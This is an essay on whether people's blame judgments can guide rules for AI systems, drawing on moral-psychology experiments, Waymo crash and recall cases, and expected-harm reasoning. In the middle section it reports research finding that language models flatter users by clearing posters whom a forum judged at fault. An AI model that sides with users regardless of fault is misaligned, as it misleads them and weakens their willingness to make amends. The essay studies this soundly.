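# Human blame judgments as a standard for how AI systems should behave

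## What blame judgments are and how they reach a machine's rules

A blame judgment is a judgment of how much an agent is at fault for an event. People judge drivers, doctors and politicians this way every day, and they now judge AI systems too, such as self-driving cars and chatbots that give advice. Engineers, regulators and courts draw on these judgments when they decide what an AI system should have done and what it should do next time. Researchers disagree about how good a guide blame is for these decisions.

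*Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, by Kneer and Skoczeń, describes two imaginary people, Frank and Su, who drive to work separately. Both are well rested and alert, and keep to the speed limit. A child jumps in front of Frank's car and dies, while Su gets to the office without incident. The difficulty is deciding whether Frank is more to blame than Su.

Psychologists can use a between-subjects design, in which each participant sees one version of a case, so one group judges Frank and another judges Su. They can also use a within-subjects design, in which every participant sees both versions and can compare them. The group that judges Frank assigns more blame than the group that judges Su, but most people who see both cases rate the two drivers the same.

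An engineer might want to base a rule for a self-driving car on these reactions. Going by the reactions to Frank, the car should drive below the limit wherever a child might appear, but going by the reactions to Su, the limit is slow enough. No rule can satisfy both, because Frank and Su did the same thing with the same information. The rule has to set the car's speed ex ante, before anyone knows whether a child will run out, whereas people judged Frank ex post, knowing about the death.

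A case much like Frank's occurred in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026. A driverless car operated by Waymo, which Alphabet owns, struck a nine-year-old who ran out between stopped vehicles near an elementary school. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the preliminary account by federal crash investigators, puts the car's speed at 17 mph in a 25-mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph zone. The child reported minor injuries. Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car had braked to under 6 mph before contact, and that by its own model a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The federal auto safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), still opened an investigation. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the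 area of a school* (2026), the agency is examining whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time.

Cases like Su's rarely get scrutiny. A near miss sometimes does, if someone sees it. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports a San Francisco father's account that a Waymo car stopped within 13 feet of his fallen two-year-old and nearly ran her over. Waymo replied that the car would not have hit her. But when nothing happens on a drive, nobody has anything to judge. As Kneer and Skoczeń point out, people outside the laboratory usually assess a single case in which harm has already occurred. Anyone who collects blame judgments from real events will therefore find many cases like Frank's and very few like Su's.

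### Four kinds of judgment

Blame is one of several moral reactions people can have to a crash. *Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021), a review of the psychological research, distinguishes norm, wrongness and blame judgments from one another and from the quick sense of good or bad that people can register in about half a second. It treats punishment separately, as a response based on moral judgments.

A norm judgment is a judgment that some act is required, permitted or forbidden, for example that drivers should slow down near schools. People typically make norm judgments about acts nobody has performed yet, and use them to teach, warn and persuade.

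To make a wrongness judgment is to say that an act broke a moral norm, regardless of its outcome. People make such judgments almost entirely about deliberate acts. Malle randomly sampled 100 uses of "morally wrong" from a large body of American English, and only one arguably concerned something unintentional. Wrongness judgments therefore fit Frank's case poorly, because he never meant to hit anyone.

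People blame agents for accidents as well as for intentional acts. They ask whether the agent caused the event and whether the agent meant to. If the agent meant to, they ask what the reasons were. If not, they ask whether the agent could and should have prevented the event. A judgment of deserved punishment also concerns what should happen to the agent. Kneer and Skoczeń asked participants about blame and punishment separately, partly because punishment ratings depend much more on the outcome.

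The evidence is mixed on whether ordinary people distinguish between these judgments. In one experiment that Malle describes, participants read about a runaway train that someone could switch onto another track, which would save several people but kill one. Of those asked whether switching was permissible, 65% said yes. In a second group, 49% called switching morally wrong, compared with the 35% or so expected if "wrong" simply meant "not permissible". Other researchers, though, have found nearly identical ratings for "wrong", "forbidden" and "blameworthy". Malle suspects that the wording made the answers more alike, since those studies asked about acts already done and used rating scales for judgments that people usually make as a yes or no.

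The distinction between norm judgments and blame judgments matters to anyone writing rules for a machine. A conduct rule (any statement, formula or learned standard that fixes what an AI system should do) has the same form as a norm judgment, because it applies to an act that the system has not yet performed. A blame judgment is about a particular past event whose outcome is known, so someone has to convert it into a conduct rule. A dataset that mixes answers to "was this allowed?" with answers to "whose fault was it?" hides that step.

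### Three routes from blame to conduct rules

Builders of AI systems use the term "ground truth" for the answers they treat as correct when they specify, train or test a system. For a photograph of a dog, the ground truth is the label "dog". Ground truth is harder to establish for conduct. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a study of flattery in language models, contrasts a user's claim that 1+1=3, which a model can check against the facts, with a user's question about whether it was wrong to leave trash in a park, which has no clear ground truth. To train or test a model on such a question, builders usually use people's answers as a substitute.

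People's ratings are one way that blame judgments reach a machine's rules. Delphi, a model released in 2021 to answer moral questions, learned from 1.7 million examples of people's judgments, which its makers compiled from five crowd-sourced datasets, according to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022). Those examples covered many kinds of moral judgment. The Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, focuses more closely on blame. The labels that researchers take from it are almost literally judgments of fault. A prompt in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) defines them for a model: the poster is at fault, the other party is to blame, both are, neither is, or the story lacks the details to tell. Readers vote on one another's comments, and the judgment with the most support becomes the official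 verdict, a process that *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (2025) describes as a collective decision.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 language models 2,000 posts in which the forum had found the poster at fault. On average, the models cleared the poster in 51% of cases. The researchers counted this as a failing of the models, but cautioned that their human responses probably reflect American norms and that they were not defining ideal behaviour. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of verdict as a target. The researchers trained models to weigh the interests of other people in the story, whom the model itself simulated, and then scored the results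 against the forum's verdicts. Their method cut the rate at which a model sided with posters the forum had condemned from 75.0% to 34.1%, where the ideal score was zero.

The same paper states that personal advice has no ground truth, yet a target of zero treats the crowd as right every time. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) instead holds that such posts typically lack a clear consensus and have no single correct judgment. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critique of Delphi, goes further and argues that the average human judgment is a poor substitute for a system of ethics, because ethical evaluation is an open-ended political process of debate.

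Blame also enters when a company rewrites a rule after an incident. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars in several cases stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drove on before the lights went off. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. After an August update changed how the software predicted the behavior of other road users, it sometimes calculated that the waiting car was blocking the bus and moved the car out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It recalled 3,067 vehicles and changed the software to prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over clearing its way.

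Nobody had been hurt, so the company acted because of fault and the risk of harm. Finding fault did not guarantee that the fix would work. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the regulator opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the known violations had happened after the fix.

Legal standards of fault are the last route by which blame judgments reach a machine's rules. US criminal law distinguishes recklessness, which is knowingly taking a substantial risk without justification, from negligence, which is failing to notice a substantial risk that one should have noticed. Traffic law has its own standards. For instance, pedestrians may not cross in the middle of a block, but in some states a driver must still make a reasonable attempt to stop for one who does. *The AV Blame Game* (2022), a blog post adapted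 from a book on autonomous vehicle safety, argues that a self-driving car that makes no such attempt is breaking the rules of the road. A manufacturer that wants to avoid legal action has good reason to build these duties into its software. Public feeling can shape the standards too. The law review article *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* argues that a sensible transport system would minimise the cost of accidents, whatever their cause, but people are often suspicious of new technology, and regulators who react to that suspicion may set stricter standards for it.

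### Expected harm and expected blame

Two quantities make it possible to say exactly what is at stake. Let *a* be an act open to the system, such as passing a school at a certain speed, and let *o* be one of the outcomes that might follow. Write p(o|a) for the ex ante probability of that outcome given the act, and h(o) for the harm it involves. The expected harm of the act is

H(a) = Σ p(o|a) h(o),

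where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes. Now write b(a,o) for the blame that people would assign if the system did *a* and *o* happened. The expected blame of the act is

B(a) = Σ p(o|a) b(a,o).

As an invented example, suppose that passing the school at 25 mph carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of injuring a child, that 15 mph carries a 1 in 400,000 chance, and that an injury counts as 1,000 units of harm. Ignoring delay, H is 0.01 at 25 mph and 0.0025 at 15 mph. If people would give 7 points of blame for an injury at 25 mph, 3 points for an injury at 15 mph and none for an uneventful trip, B is 0.00007 at 25 mph and 0.0000075 at 15 mph. H and B have different units, but only the ranking of the speeds matters, and 15 mph ranks better on both.

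The central question about blame as a standard is whether this holds in general: does the act that minimises B also minimise H?

Minimising expected blame would always minimise expected harm if blame were proportional to harm. Then b(a,o) = k·h(o) for some positive constant k, so B(a) would equal k·H(a) and the two rankings would be identical. At the other extreme, people might ignore outcomes and blame only the decision. Then b(a,o) would be the same for every *o*, and since the probabilities add up to 1, B(a) would equal the blame people assign to the decision. Whether minimising B(a) also minimised harm would depend on how well people judge decisions.

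Actual blame lies between these extremes, because it depends on the outcome, the act, and who else was at fault. The rankings can therefore differ. *The AV Blame Game* describes an imaginary vehicle that is never at fault in a crash but is still twice as dangerous as a human-driven one.

Measuring the term b(a,o) adds a further complication. Frank's drive and Su's drive are the same *a* with a different *o*. If each drive were rated by a separate group, an engineer would get two quite different values of *b*, but raters who saw both drives would mostly give the same value twice. So B can change with the design of the survey even when the events being judged are the same.

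### The case for using blame

One reason to use blame as a standard, even if harm is what matters, is that people are very practised at it. Malle calls blame the most flexible and sophisticated of the moral judgments. People can reach a blame judgment in about 1.6 seconds, and they revise one within about 2.5 seconds of learning something relevant. They tend to look for information in a sensible order, considering causes and intentions before reasons or whether the agent could have prevented the event. Their first estimate does not appear to bias later ones, as it does in many other human judgments. Researchers disagree about how people combine all this information, and some psychologists think that an initial flash of disapproval steers the rest of the judgment.

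This kind of practice lets people judge situations that rule writers didn't foresee. Waymo's software had rules about priority vehicles and about waiting for school buses, and in some situations it ranked them badly. Onlookers didn't need a prior ranking to see that a car should not pull away from a stopped school bus. Claims Journal reports that Austin's school district recorded 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing.

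People also consider more than damage when they assign blame. Malle describes experiments that varied an agent's intention and the outcome independently, in which participants judged a failed attempt to do harm more severely than an accident that did harm. For accidents, people judge the agent's care by asking whether it could and should have prevented what happened. The Santa Monica crash shows why that is useful. Waymo's comparison of 6 mph with 14 mph concerns a human driver "in this same situation", so it is mainly about how fast the car reacted once the child appeared. People assigning blame would also ask about the several seconds before that, and whether a careful driver would have been doing 17 mph past a line of stopped cars outside a school. Answering that question could prevent more injuries than faster braking would.

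Outsiders' blame judgments can give chatbot developers information that users' approval does not. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants discussed a conflict with a model that either took their side or did not. They rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted the flattering model more, even though it left them less willing to make amends. Training on users' ratings will therefore tend to produce a model that tells people they were right. Outsiders have no stake in the conflict and may consider the other person involved, who is not in the chat.

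Blame is also open to correction. People who blame someone in public have to be ready to give grounds, and others can answer that the accused did not mean it or could not have known. Malle thinks this demand for grounds may be part of what makes the judgments careful. He acknowledges in the same review that people have a lot of leeway in imagining what an agent could have done or known, and that they sometimes use it to suit themselves. Developers usually collect blame judgments as ratings, and an anonymous rater who clicks a number from 1 to 7 faces a much weaker demand for grounds than someone accusing a neighbour.

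The most practical argument is that people are unlikely to trust a system that they keep finding at fault, and a car that would halve road deaths saves nobody if the public will not accept it. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release *Semi-Autonomous Cars* warns that acceptance of self-driving vehicles will remain uncertain until researchers understand how people distribute blame for crashes. But if trust depends on blame, people can also end up trusting a faulty machine. The study behind that press release, *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020), used imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When both had made errors, participants blamed the machine less than the human, and the researchers expect the public to react too little to faults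 in such cars.

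## How people decide whom to blame and how much

The formula for expected blame uses a single number, b(a,o), for the blame people assign when a system does *a* and *o* happens. An engineer who wants to base a conduct rule on that number needs to know what affects it. Psychologists have proposed three main models of how people assign blame. The models share most of their factors, such as cause and intention, but differ on whether people weigh the evidence before they blame, or blame first and then interpret the evidence to fit.

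A fictional car crash from an experiment in *Culpable Causation* (Alicke, 1992) is a convenient test case. John is driving home at about 40 mph in a 30-mph zone. A large tree branch covers the stop sign at an intersection, so John doesn't see the sign and hits a car coming from the other direction. John is unhurt, but the other driver has cuts, a broken collarbone and a fractured arm.

### The path model

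In *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, the psychologists Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe argue that people decide on blame by answering a series of questions, each of which arises only once they have answered the one before. They called this a step model. The later name, path model, suits it better because the steps branch halfway through.

Someone who hears about John's crash first registers that something bad has happened. Any distress at this stage is about the injuries, since the observer doesn't yet know what caused them. The observer then asks whether an agent caused them. If the branch had fallen on the other car, the observer would blame no one, because a tree isn't an agent. But John drove into the car, so the observer asks whether he meant to.

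If an agent acted intentionally, people look at the reasons. A schoolboy who hurts another boy to defend his sister from a bully gets less blame than one who wants to start a fight. If the agent did not intend the event, people ask whether the agent should and could have prevented it. John plainly had a duty not to hit other cars. It is harder to say whether he could have avoided hitting one, because he had to be able to foresee the collision and physically able to prevent it. He couldn't see the sign, but he knew he was speeding, and at 30 mph he might have stopped in time. People will blame him somewhat, and how much depends on how much difference they think a lower speed would have made.

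The question about duty also explains why people blame a dog's owner when the dog bites a child in the park. People accept an omission as a cause, and the owner could and should have used a leash. Malle and his co-authors admit that this part of the model has little direct evidence. Most experiments use characters who obviously had a duty to prevent the harm. In the few that varied the duty, participants saw people higher up in an organisation as having stronger obligations, and blamed them more when things went wrong.

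Malle and colleagues call their model "blame-late" because blame comes after the conclusions about cause and state of mind. The model allows for skipped steps, default assumptions and motivated reasoning, so a single biased judgment can't refute it. Evidence against the model would have to show that people's blame judgments are normally biased.

### Culpable control

*Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* (Alicke, 2000) makes roughly this claim. In its model, people do examine the evidence, looking for three kinds of control: whether the agent acted freely and on purpose, how far the act caused the harm, and whether the agent wanted and foresaw the result. John chose to speed. His driving caused the injuries, although the branch contributed, and he neither wanted nor expected them. So far, the model uses much the same factors as the path model.

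People have quick emotional reactions, which Alicke calls spontaneous evaluations. They may react to the harm itself or to irrelevant traits such as a person's looks, race or reputation. A negative reaction makes people want to blame whoever provoked it. They then exaggerate how much control that person had, settle for weaker evidence, or look for facts that support blaming them. Alicke calls this blame validation. People blame by default and often adjust too little when they learn of mitigating circumstances.

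John's crash comes from the best-known evidence for this view, a study in which Alicke gave the story to 174 psychology students. Half read that John was hurrying home to hide an anniversary present from his parents, and half that he was hurrying home to hide a vial of cocaine. Alicke also varied whether the other contributor to the crash was the branch, oil spilled on the road, or the second driver running a stop sign. The students then completed the sentence "The primary cause of this accident was".

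John's speed and the other driver's injuries were the same in both versions, but 43 of 87 students named John when he had a present to hide, and 69 of 87 named him when he had cocaine to hide. The change was clearest where the other driver had run the stop sign. In that case, 8 of 29 students named John in the present version and 17 of 29 in the cocaine version. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average rating of John as a cause rose from 5.70 to 6.50, and the average rating of his responsibility rose from 6.10 to 6.98.

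In a second experiment, 290 students read about Robert, who missed a concert after four mishaps on the way. Alicke told them to assume that each mishap had delayed him by the same amount. One mishap was always Robert's own fault, such as being stopped by the police for driving 60 mph in a 25-mph zone, and the other three were mostly bad luck. When asked how Robert could have made it to the concert, the students picked out the blameworthy mishap more than the others.

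It is debatable how much this shows about blame, because the students who read about John rated cause, responsibility and compensation, but not blame itself. If they had blamed the John with the cocaine more, the path model could have explained it easily, because speeding is intentional and, in the model, people consider the reasons for intentional acts. But the model does not predict that John's motive would change how much people see him as a cause, because they are supposed to judge causation before they consider his reasons.

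The evidence for Alicke's model can also be explained in other ways. Malle objects that it is mostly indirect, because researchers usually change a detail that ought to provoke dislike but don't measure the dislike. Information about character also leads people to infer other things. Some students may have assumed that a man with cocaine at home was a worse driver, or was high at the wheel. In an experiment Elizabeth Gilbert describes, a character called Julia either had or lacked certain knowledge. When she had it, participants imagined preventing the outcome in ways that were more under her control, and those thoughts predicted higher ratings of her as a cause. People might therefore see someone as more of a cause without having condemned them first.

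Another experiment by Alicke and colleagues is harder to explain this way. A homeowner shoots a man in an upstairs bedroom, taking him for an intruder. The man is either a violent criminal who has burgled other homes nearby or the boyfriend of the homeowner's daughter, who has come to collect clothes for a beach trip. When the victim was the boyfriend, participants blamed the homeowner more and thought that the homeowner's two beers and bad mood had played a larger part in the shooting. But these causal ratings did not account for the difference in blame. Alicke concludes that participants blamed the homeowner because of who had been shot, and then found causes to justify the blame. Malle considers statistical patterns of this kind inconclusive, and settling which judgment came first would require tracking people's reactions from moment to moment.

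### Two processes

The third model does not rely on an initial dislike. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) starts with two drunk drivers, Hal and Peter, who both lose control on a snowy road. Hal hits a neighbour's tree, and Peter hits and kills a young girl. In Massachusetts at the time, Hal could expect a $250 fine, while Peter faced at least two and a half years in prison. Most people feel that the two men behaved equally badly, yet it seems wrong to fine Peter only $250 or to imprison Hal.

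Cushman's explanation is that people reach moral judgments through two processes. In one, they start with the act and consider what the agent believed and wanted. In the other, they start with the harm and look for whoever caused it. Judgments of wrongness depend almost entirely on the first process, while blame depends on both. John didn't want to hurt anyone or believe that he would, but he caused the crash that broke someone's collarbone. If Cushman is right, people will blame him more for the crash than the wrongness of his conduct alone would suggest.

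To test this, Cushman wrote stories that varied the agent's belief, the agent's desire and the consequence separately. In one, Jenny is welding in a sculpture class while her partner holds the metal. She either wants to burn her partner's hand or doesn't, and either thinks the heat will travel down the metal or doesn't. Her partner is then burned, or happens to let go in time. Cushman wrote all eight versions for each of eight settings, and each participant read one story per setting. Separate groups of 160 participants rated how wrong the behaviour was, how much blame the agent deserved, how permissible the behaviour was, and how much punishment the agent deserved.

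The table gives the share of the variation in average ratings that each factor explained. Random error and interactions between the factors account for the rest.

| Judgment | Belief | Desire | Consequence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

In Cushman's stories, the agent's beliefs mattered most for every question, but the consequence mattered about seven times as much for blame as for wrongness. Stories with a worse injury or a vaguer belief could give different results.

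Two more experiments included cases in which something other than the agent's action harmed the victim. In one, Jenny tries to burn her partner and fails, but her partner then picks up a different piece of hot metal and is burned anyway. People blamed Jenny less in this case than when nobody was burned. In the other, a runner named Brown sprinkles poppy seeds on the salad of his rival, Smith, because he mistakenly believes Smith is fatally allergic to them. When Smith was unharmed, 19.5% of participants gave Brown no prison time, compared with 34.5% when Smith died from hazelnuts that were already in the salad. In a second sample, the figures were 16% and 45%. Participants who did punish Brown chose similar sentences in both versions.

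Cushman calls this "blame blocking". When there is a death to explain, people look for its cause and find the hazelnuts, and some never consider what Brown was trying to do. Nothing distracts them from his intentions if nobody dies. The poisoning result comes from one pair of stories, so it needs repeating with others. Still, it counts against the idea that blame is a rough measure of harm, because a worse outcome made people more lenient towards the same act.

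Guglielmo (2015), in *Moral judgment as information processing*, points out that the model treats harm and the causing of harm as one input, although Cushman's own results show that they work differently. The stories also state what the agent believed and wanted, whereas in ordinary life people have to infer these things, and may infer them from the outcome. Malle suspects that the questions produce some of the gap between wrongness and blame, since "how wrong was the behaviour?" is about an act and "how much blame does the agent deserve?" is about a person and everything that followed.

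The stories also omit whether the person was negligent. The reader learns that Jenny did not expect to burn anyone, but not whether she should have foreseen it. Readers told that her partner was burned may infer that she was careless, and Nobes (2023) attributes most of the effect of outcomes on blame for accidents to such inferences. This makes Cushman's results more consistent with the path model, in which people look for carelessness when harm is unintended.

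### Changing one's mind, and having to justify it

In a series of experiments in 2019, Monroe and Malle asked participants to rate how much blame someone deserved for a bad event, told them something new about its cause or the person's reasons, and asked them to rate the blame again. Participants raised their ratings for damaging facts and lowered them for excuses by comparable amounts, and stronger facts produced larger changes. This held even when participants had to do a second mental task at the same time. These results fit the path model, which predicts that people will adjust blame as far as the facts warrant in either direction. If people blamed first and justified later, they should have welcomed the damaging facts and resisted the excuses.

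These results are evidence against the idea that people usually settle on how much to blame someone and then look for reasons to justify it. They don't show that the first ratings were fair, because someone who starts by blaming a disliked driver too much can still respond sensibly to each new fact.

Other research suggests that people judge less carefully when they are busy. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people under mental load could still tell accidents from deliberate harm, but judged the accidents more harshly. The load had no such effect on how they judged failed attempts. These findings may be compatible with Monroe and Malle's, because Monroe and Malle gave participants a relevant fact and measured how their judgments changed, whereas the other experiments measured how people weighed innocent intentions against a bad outcome in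 a single judgment. Kupfer and colleagues expect people to rely even less on intentions outside the laboratory, where the relevant facts are often subtle or missing.

The same review raises a problem for Alicke's culpable control model. If being upset by a bad outcome distorts how people read the agent's mind, it should also distort their judgments of wrongness, yet the outcome hardly affects those judgments in Cushman's data. A defender of the model could reply that Cushman's stories left no room for this distortion because they included exactly what the agent thought.

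Monroe and Malle attribute this even-handedness to people's need to justify public blame. Blame can harm both the accused and the accuser, so others expect evidence that it is justified. The best evidence is the same information that people use to reach a judgment, according to the path model.

If this is correct, blame should get worse when nobody asks people to justify it. Monroe and Malle looked for such a case in American politics, where few people will challenge an accusation against the other side. Strong partisans did give less weight to excuses when the wrongdoer belonged to the opposing party. But Monroe and Malle varied who the wrongdoer was and assumed that the demand for justification would change as a result. Dislike of the other party would produce the same result, as Alicke's model predicts.

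The evidence that supports the theory is also puzzling, because participants in the other experiments were even-handed even though they were giving ratings to a researcher, not accusing anyone to their face. Perhaps people are so used to justifying blame that they keep the habit when they answer a survey. If so, a company that pays strangers to rate an AI system's conduct may get careful judgments without asking for justification, at least while the raters have no strong feelings about the system or its maker. It would be safer to ask raters for their reasons and let others challenge them.

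### Which inputs concern the decision

A conduct rule can depend only on what was true before the outcome: what the agent knew, what it was trying to do, what it owed to others and what it was able to do. In John's case, that includes his speed, the branch over the sign, which limited what he could know, and the chance of meeting another car at the intersection. It excludes the fact that a car arrived at that moment, and the broken collarbone. John's reason for speeding is relevant in principle, since a dying passenger might have justified it, but the difference between the present and the cocaine has no bearing on how fast he should have driven.

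If the path model is right, a designer can collect the useful inputs to blame judgments separately and leave out the severity of the injury. The designer would ask raters what a car should have done, what it could have foreseen and whether it could have stopped, rather than how much blame it deserves. An answer such as "it should have slowed down where parked cars hid the pavement" is close to a rule the car could follow.

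If Alicke is right, asking separate questions won't be enough, because dislike will bias the answer to each one. The designer then has to withhold whatever provokes the dislike, including the injury, the victim's character and perhaps the name of the company. Video needs particular care. Alicke cites an experiment in which people read a murder trial transcript, and those who then watched footage of the crime scene required less proof to convict than those who watched footage of another murder or none. Raters who watch a crash to the end might likewise require less proof that the car was at fault, so a designer could stop the recording just before the impact.

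Cushman's results suggest asking people whether an act was wrong or permissible instead of how much blame it deserves. In those stories, this change cut the share explained by the consequence from 22% to 3%. However, people mostly reserve the word "wrong" for deliberate acts. They can say that John was wrong to speed, but a car that fails to notice a child has not deliberately done anything, so the question could miss the carelessness that the designer needs to know about.

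Even an input that does concern the decision can mislead. In Cushman's first experiment the effects of mental states and consequences roughly added up, so for a single kind of injury one can write the blame after an injury as m(a) + c. Here m(a) is the part that comes from what the agent believed and wanted, and c is the extra blame for the injury. If p(a) is the chance of an injury and people judge only the trips that end in one, expected blame is

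B(a) = p(a) × [m(a) + c].

For example, one car might estimate the risk to pedestrians, slow down and continue despite a remaining risk of 1 injury in 100,000 trips, while another makes no estimate and injures someone in 2 of every 100,000. If c is 2 points for both cars, but m is 5 for the car that estimated the risk and 1 for the car that didn't, expected blame per trip is 0.00007 for the first car and 0.00006 for the second. The second car gets less expected blame even though it injures twice as many people.

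These numbers are invented. People might well give the first car credit for slowing down. They might also blame the second car for failing to look, as the path model predicts when an agent could and should have known better, but only if someone tells them the car could have looked.

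## How a bad outcome raises blame

Experiments on accidents suggest that a designer can't isolate people's judgment of a decision, m(a), by subtracting the injury's share, c, from the total blame. When people learn that someone got hurt, they also change their minds about what the agent should have known, so the injury raises m(a) as well as adding c.

### Two biases

Suppose a surgeon recommends an operation that 95 of every 100 patients survive, and the patient dies. An observer shows outcome bias if they accept the 95% figure but still judge the recommendation to be worse than they would have if the patient had lived. If the observer instead decides that the patient was obviously too weak and that anyone could have seen the death coming, they show hindsight bias, because the death has changed their estimate of the risk.

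The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described outcome bias in 1988. Baruch Fischhoff had provided the first experimental evidence of hindsight bias in 1975, and called it "creeping determinism" because past events come to seem inevitable. Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues explain in *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability* (2020) that researchers now use "hindsight bias" for three things. People may misremember what they predicted, think that an event was inevitable, or, most importantly for blame, think that it was foreseeable.

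An event seems more foreseeable when people can easily tell a story of how it came about. People who struggle to imagine a different outcome also tend to take that difficulty as a sign that no other outcome was likely. Two reviews that pooled earlier experiments found average effects of d = 0.39 and d = 0.35, where d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. Both figures fall between the conventional values for a small effect (0.2) and a medium one (0.5).

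The two biases are hard to separate when nobody knows the true risk. Observers then have to estimate it, already knowing what happened. If they overestimate it, the decision will look worse to them even if they judge decisions purely by their risks. So hindsight bias alone could explain why people blame an unlucky surgeon more than a lucky one, and researchers have to measure people's estimates of the risk to find out whether it does.

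### A flood judged before and after

American courts often define reasonable care with a formula from the judge Learned Hand. If P is the probability of an accident, L is the loss it would cause and B is the cost of a precaution, then it is negligent to skip the precaution when

B < P × L.

The court has to use the probability of the accident as it stood beforehand, but people apply this rule after the accident has happened. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested whether people can follow it.

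In the study, 76 Stanford students watched a half-hour slide show with recorded testimony about a new drawbridge in Duluth. Ships didn't use the river in winter, but ice or a loose boat could get stuck under the bridge and cause a flood. An operator who could raise the bridge would cost $100,000 a winter, and a flood would do $1 million of damage. By Hand's formula, the city should hire the operator if the chance of a flood is above 10% a year. The testimony didn't settle whether the chance was that high. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, though never as high as the bridge. One dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in ten winters, while a retired inspector claimed four or five in 40 years.

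One group watched a planning meeting and decided whether the city should hire an operator. Everyone else watched a trial in which the owner of a flooded bakery was suing the city. The city had not hired an operator, and a barge had lodged under the bridge in the first winter. Of the 25 people at the planning meeting, 6 (24%) wanted the operator, but 29 of the 51 people at the trial (57%) held the city liable for not hiring one. The people at the trial also gave higher estimates of the yearly chance of a flood, although the judge had told them to use only the information available at the time.

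For about half of the people at the trial, the judge added that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of how events could have gone differently. This warning made almost no difference, since 14 of the 25 people who heard it held the city liable, compared with 15 of the 26 who did not hear it.

Hindsight may not explain the whole gap. The two groups had somewhat different jobs, since the planners were choosing a policy and the jurors were deciding whether someone was at fault, though both had to apply the same 10% test. The students may also have chosen a side of the 10% line first and then picked an estimate to match. Among those who wanted the operator or held the city liable, the average estimate was 15.9% at the meeting and 17.8% at the trial. Among those who decided against the operator or against liability, it was 7.0% and 6.5%. Some may even have started from the verdict,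 as Alicke's model of blame would predict. The experiment also can't show which group was closer to the truth. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that people might underestimate dangers that have never materialised, in which case the planners were the biased group.

If the true chance of a flood is 5% a year, the operator costs $100,000 and prevents an expected $50,000 of damage. A city that wants to avoid losing in court will still hire one. Kamin and Rachlinski expect potential defendants to overspend on safety for this reason. A conduct rule for an AI system would also require excessive precautions if it were based on such verdicts.

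### The farm by the river

The most detailed evidence on how an outcome affects blame comes from Kneer and Skoczeń, who ran ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants.

The main story is about Ms. Russel, a strawberry farmer whose pickers live beside a river that flooded two years ago. She has paid for flood protection in previous years. This year she doesn't expect a flood, so she spends the money on new kitchens for the workers. In one version, the river stays low and the workers enjoy their kitchens. In the other, a downpour that nobody expected floods the houses overnight, and a worker and his two children die.

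In the first experiment, 169 people in the United States each read one version. They rated how likely a flood had been "from an objective point of view" and whether Ms. Russel had good reasons to believe there would be no flood (Kneer and Skoczeń call this the subjective probability). They then rated whether she was aware of a substantial risk (recklessness), whether she should have been aware of one (negligence), how blameworthy she was, and how much punishment she deserved.

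The deaths made every rating harsher. The effect was d = 0.66 for objective probability, 0.78 for subjective probability, 0.61 for negligence and 0.33 for recklessness. It was 0.70 for blame, or about 1.3 points on a seven-point scale, and 1.18 for punishment, or almost 2 points.

To find out how the deaths affected blame, Kneer and Skoczeń used mediation analysis, which checks whether an effect remains among people who gave similar answers to some other question. Once they accounted for subjective probability and negligence, the outcome no longer had a significant effect on blame. The results fit a chain of inferences in which people who read about the flood thought Ms. Russel had less reason to feel safe, so they thought she should have seen the risk, and so they blamed her more. Recklessness played no significant part, so readers were blaming her for missing a danger that only looked obvious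 afterwards, rather than for ignoring one she knew about.

Punishment differed in that the chain accounted for about a third of the effect, and the other two thirds seemed to come directly from the deaths.

The blame that people assign can therefore be written as

b(a,o) = m(a, q(o)) + c(o),

where q(o) is the chance of harm as people estimate it once they know the outcome *o*, and c(o) is whatever the outcome adds directly. For blame, most of the difference between a good and a bad outcome comes from q. If the question is about punishment, c matters more.

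### Judging both farmers at once

In the second experiment, 84 people read both versions side by side, with the other farmer named Ms. Miller. The effect of the outcome fell to 0.49 for blame and 0.63 for punishment. Over 60% of participants blamed the two women equally, but only 49% thought they deserved the same punishment. About 80% gave the two women the same probability of a flood, counting differences of up to five points as equal because the 100-point slider was hard to set precisely.

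Kneer and Skoczeń repeated all five experiments with a second story, in which John tests a repaired car by speeding through an intersection on a usually deserted highway. Either he meets nobody, or he hits another car and injures its driver. Of the people who saw both endings, 90% thought John equally negligent in each and 86% blamed him equally, but only 48% chose the same punishment. The outcome therefore still affects blame when people can compare the two endings, but that effect comes from a minority of them.

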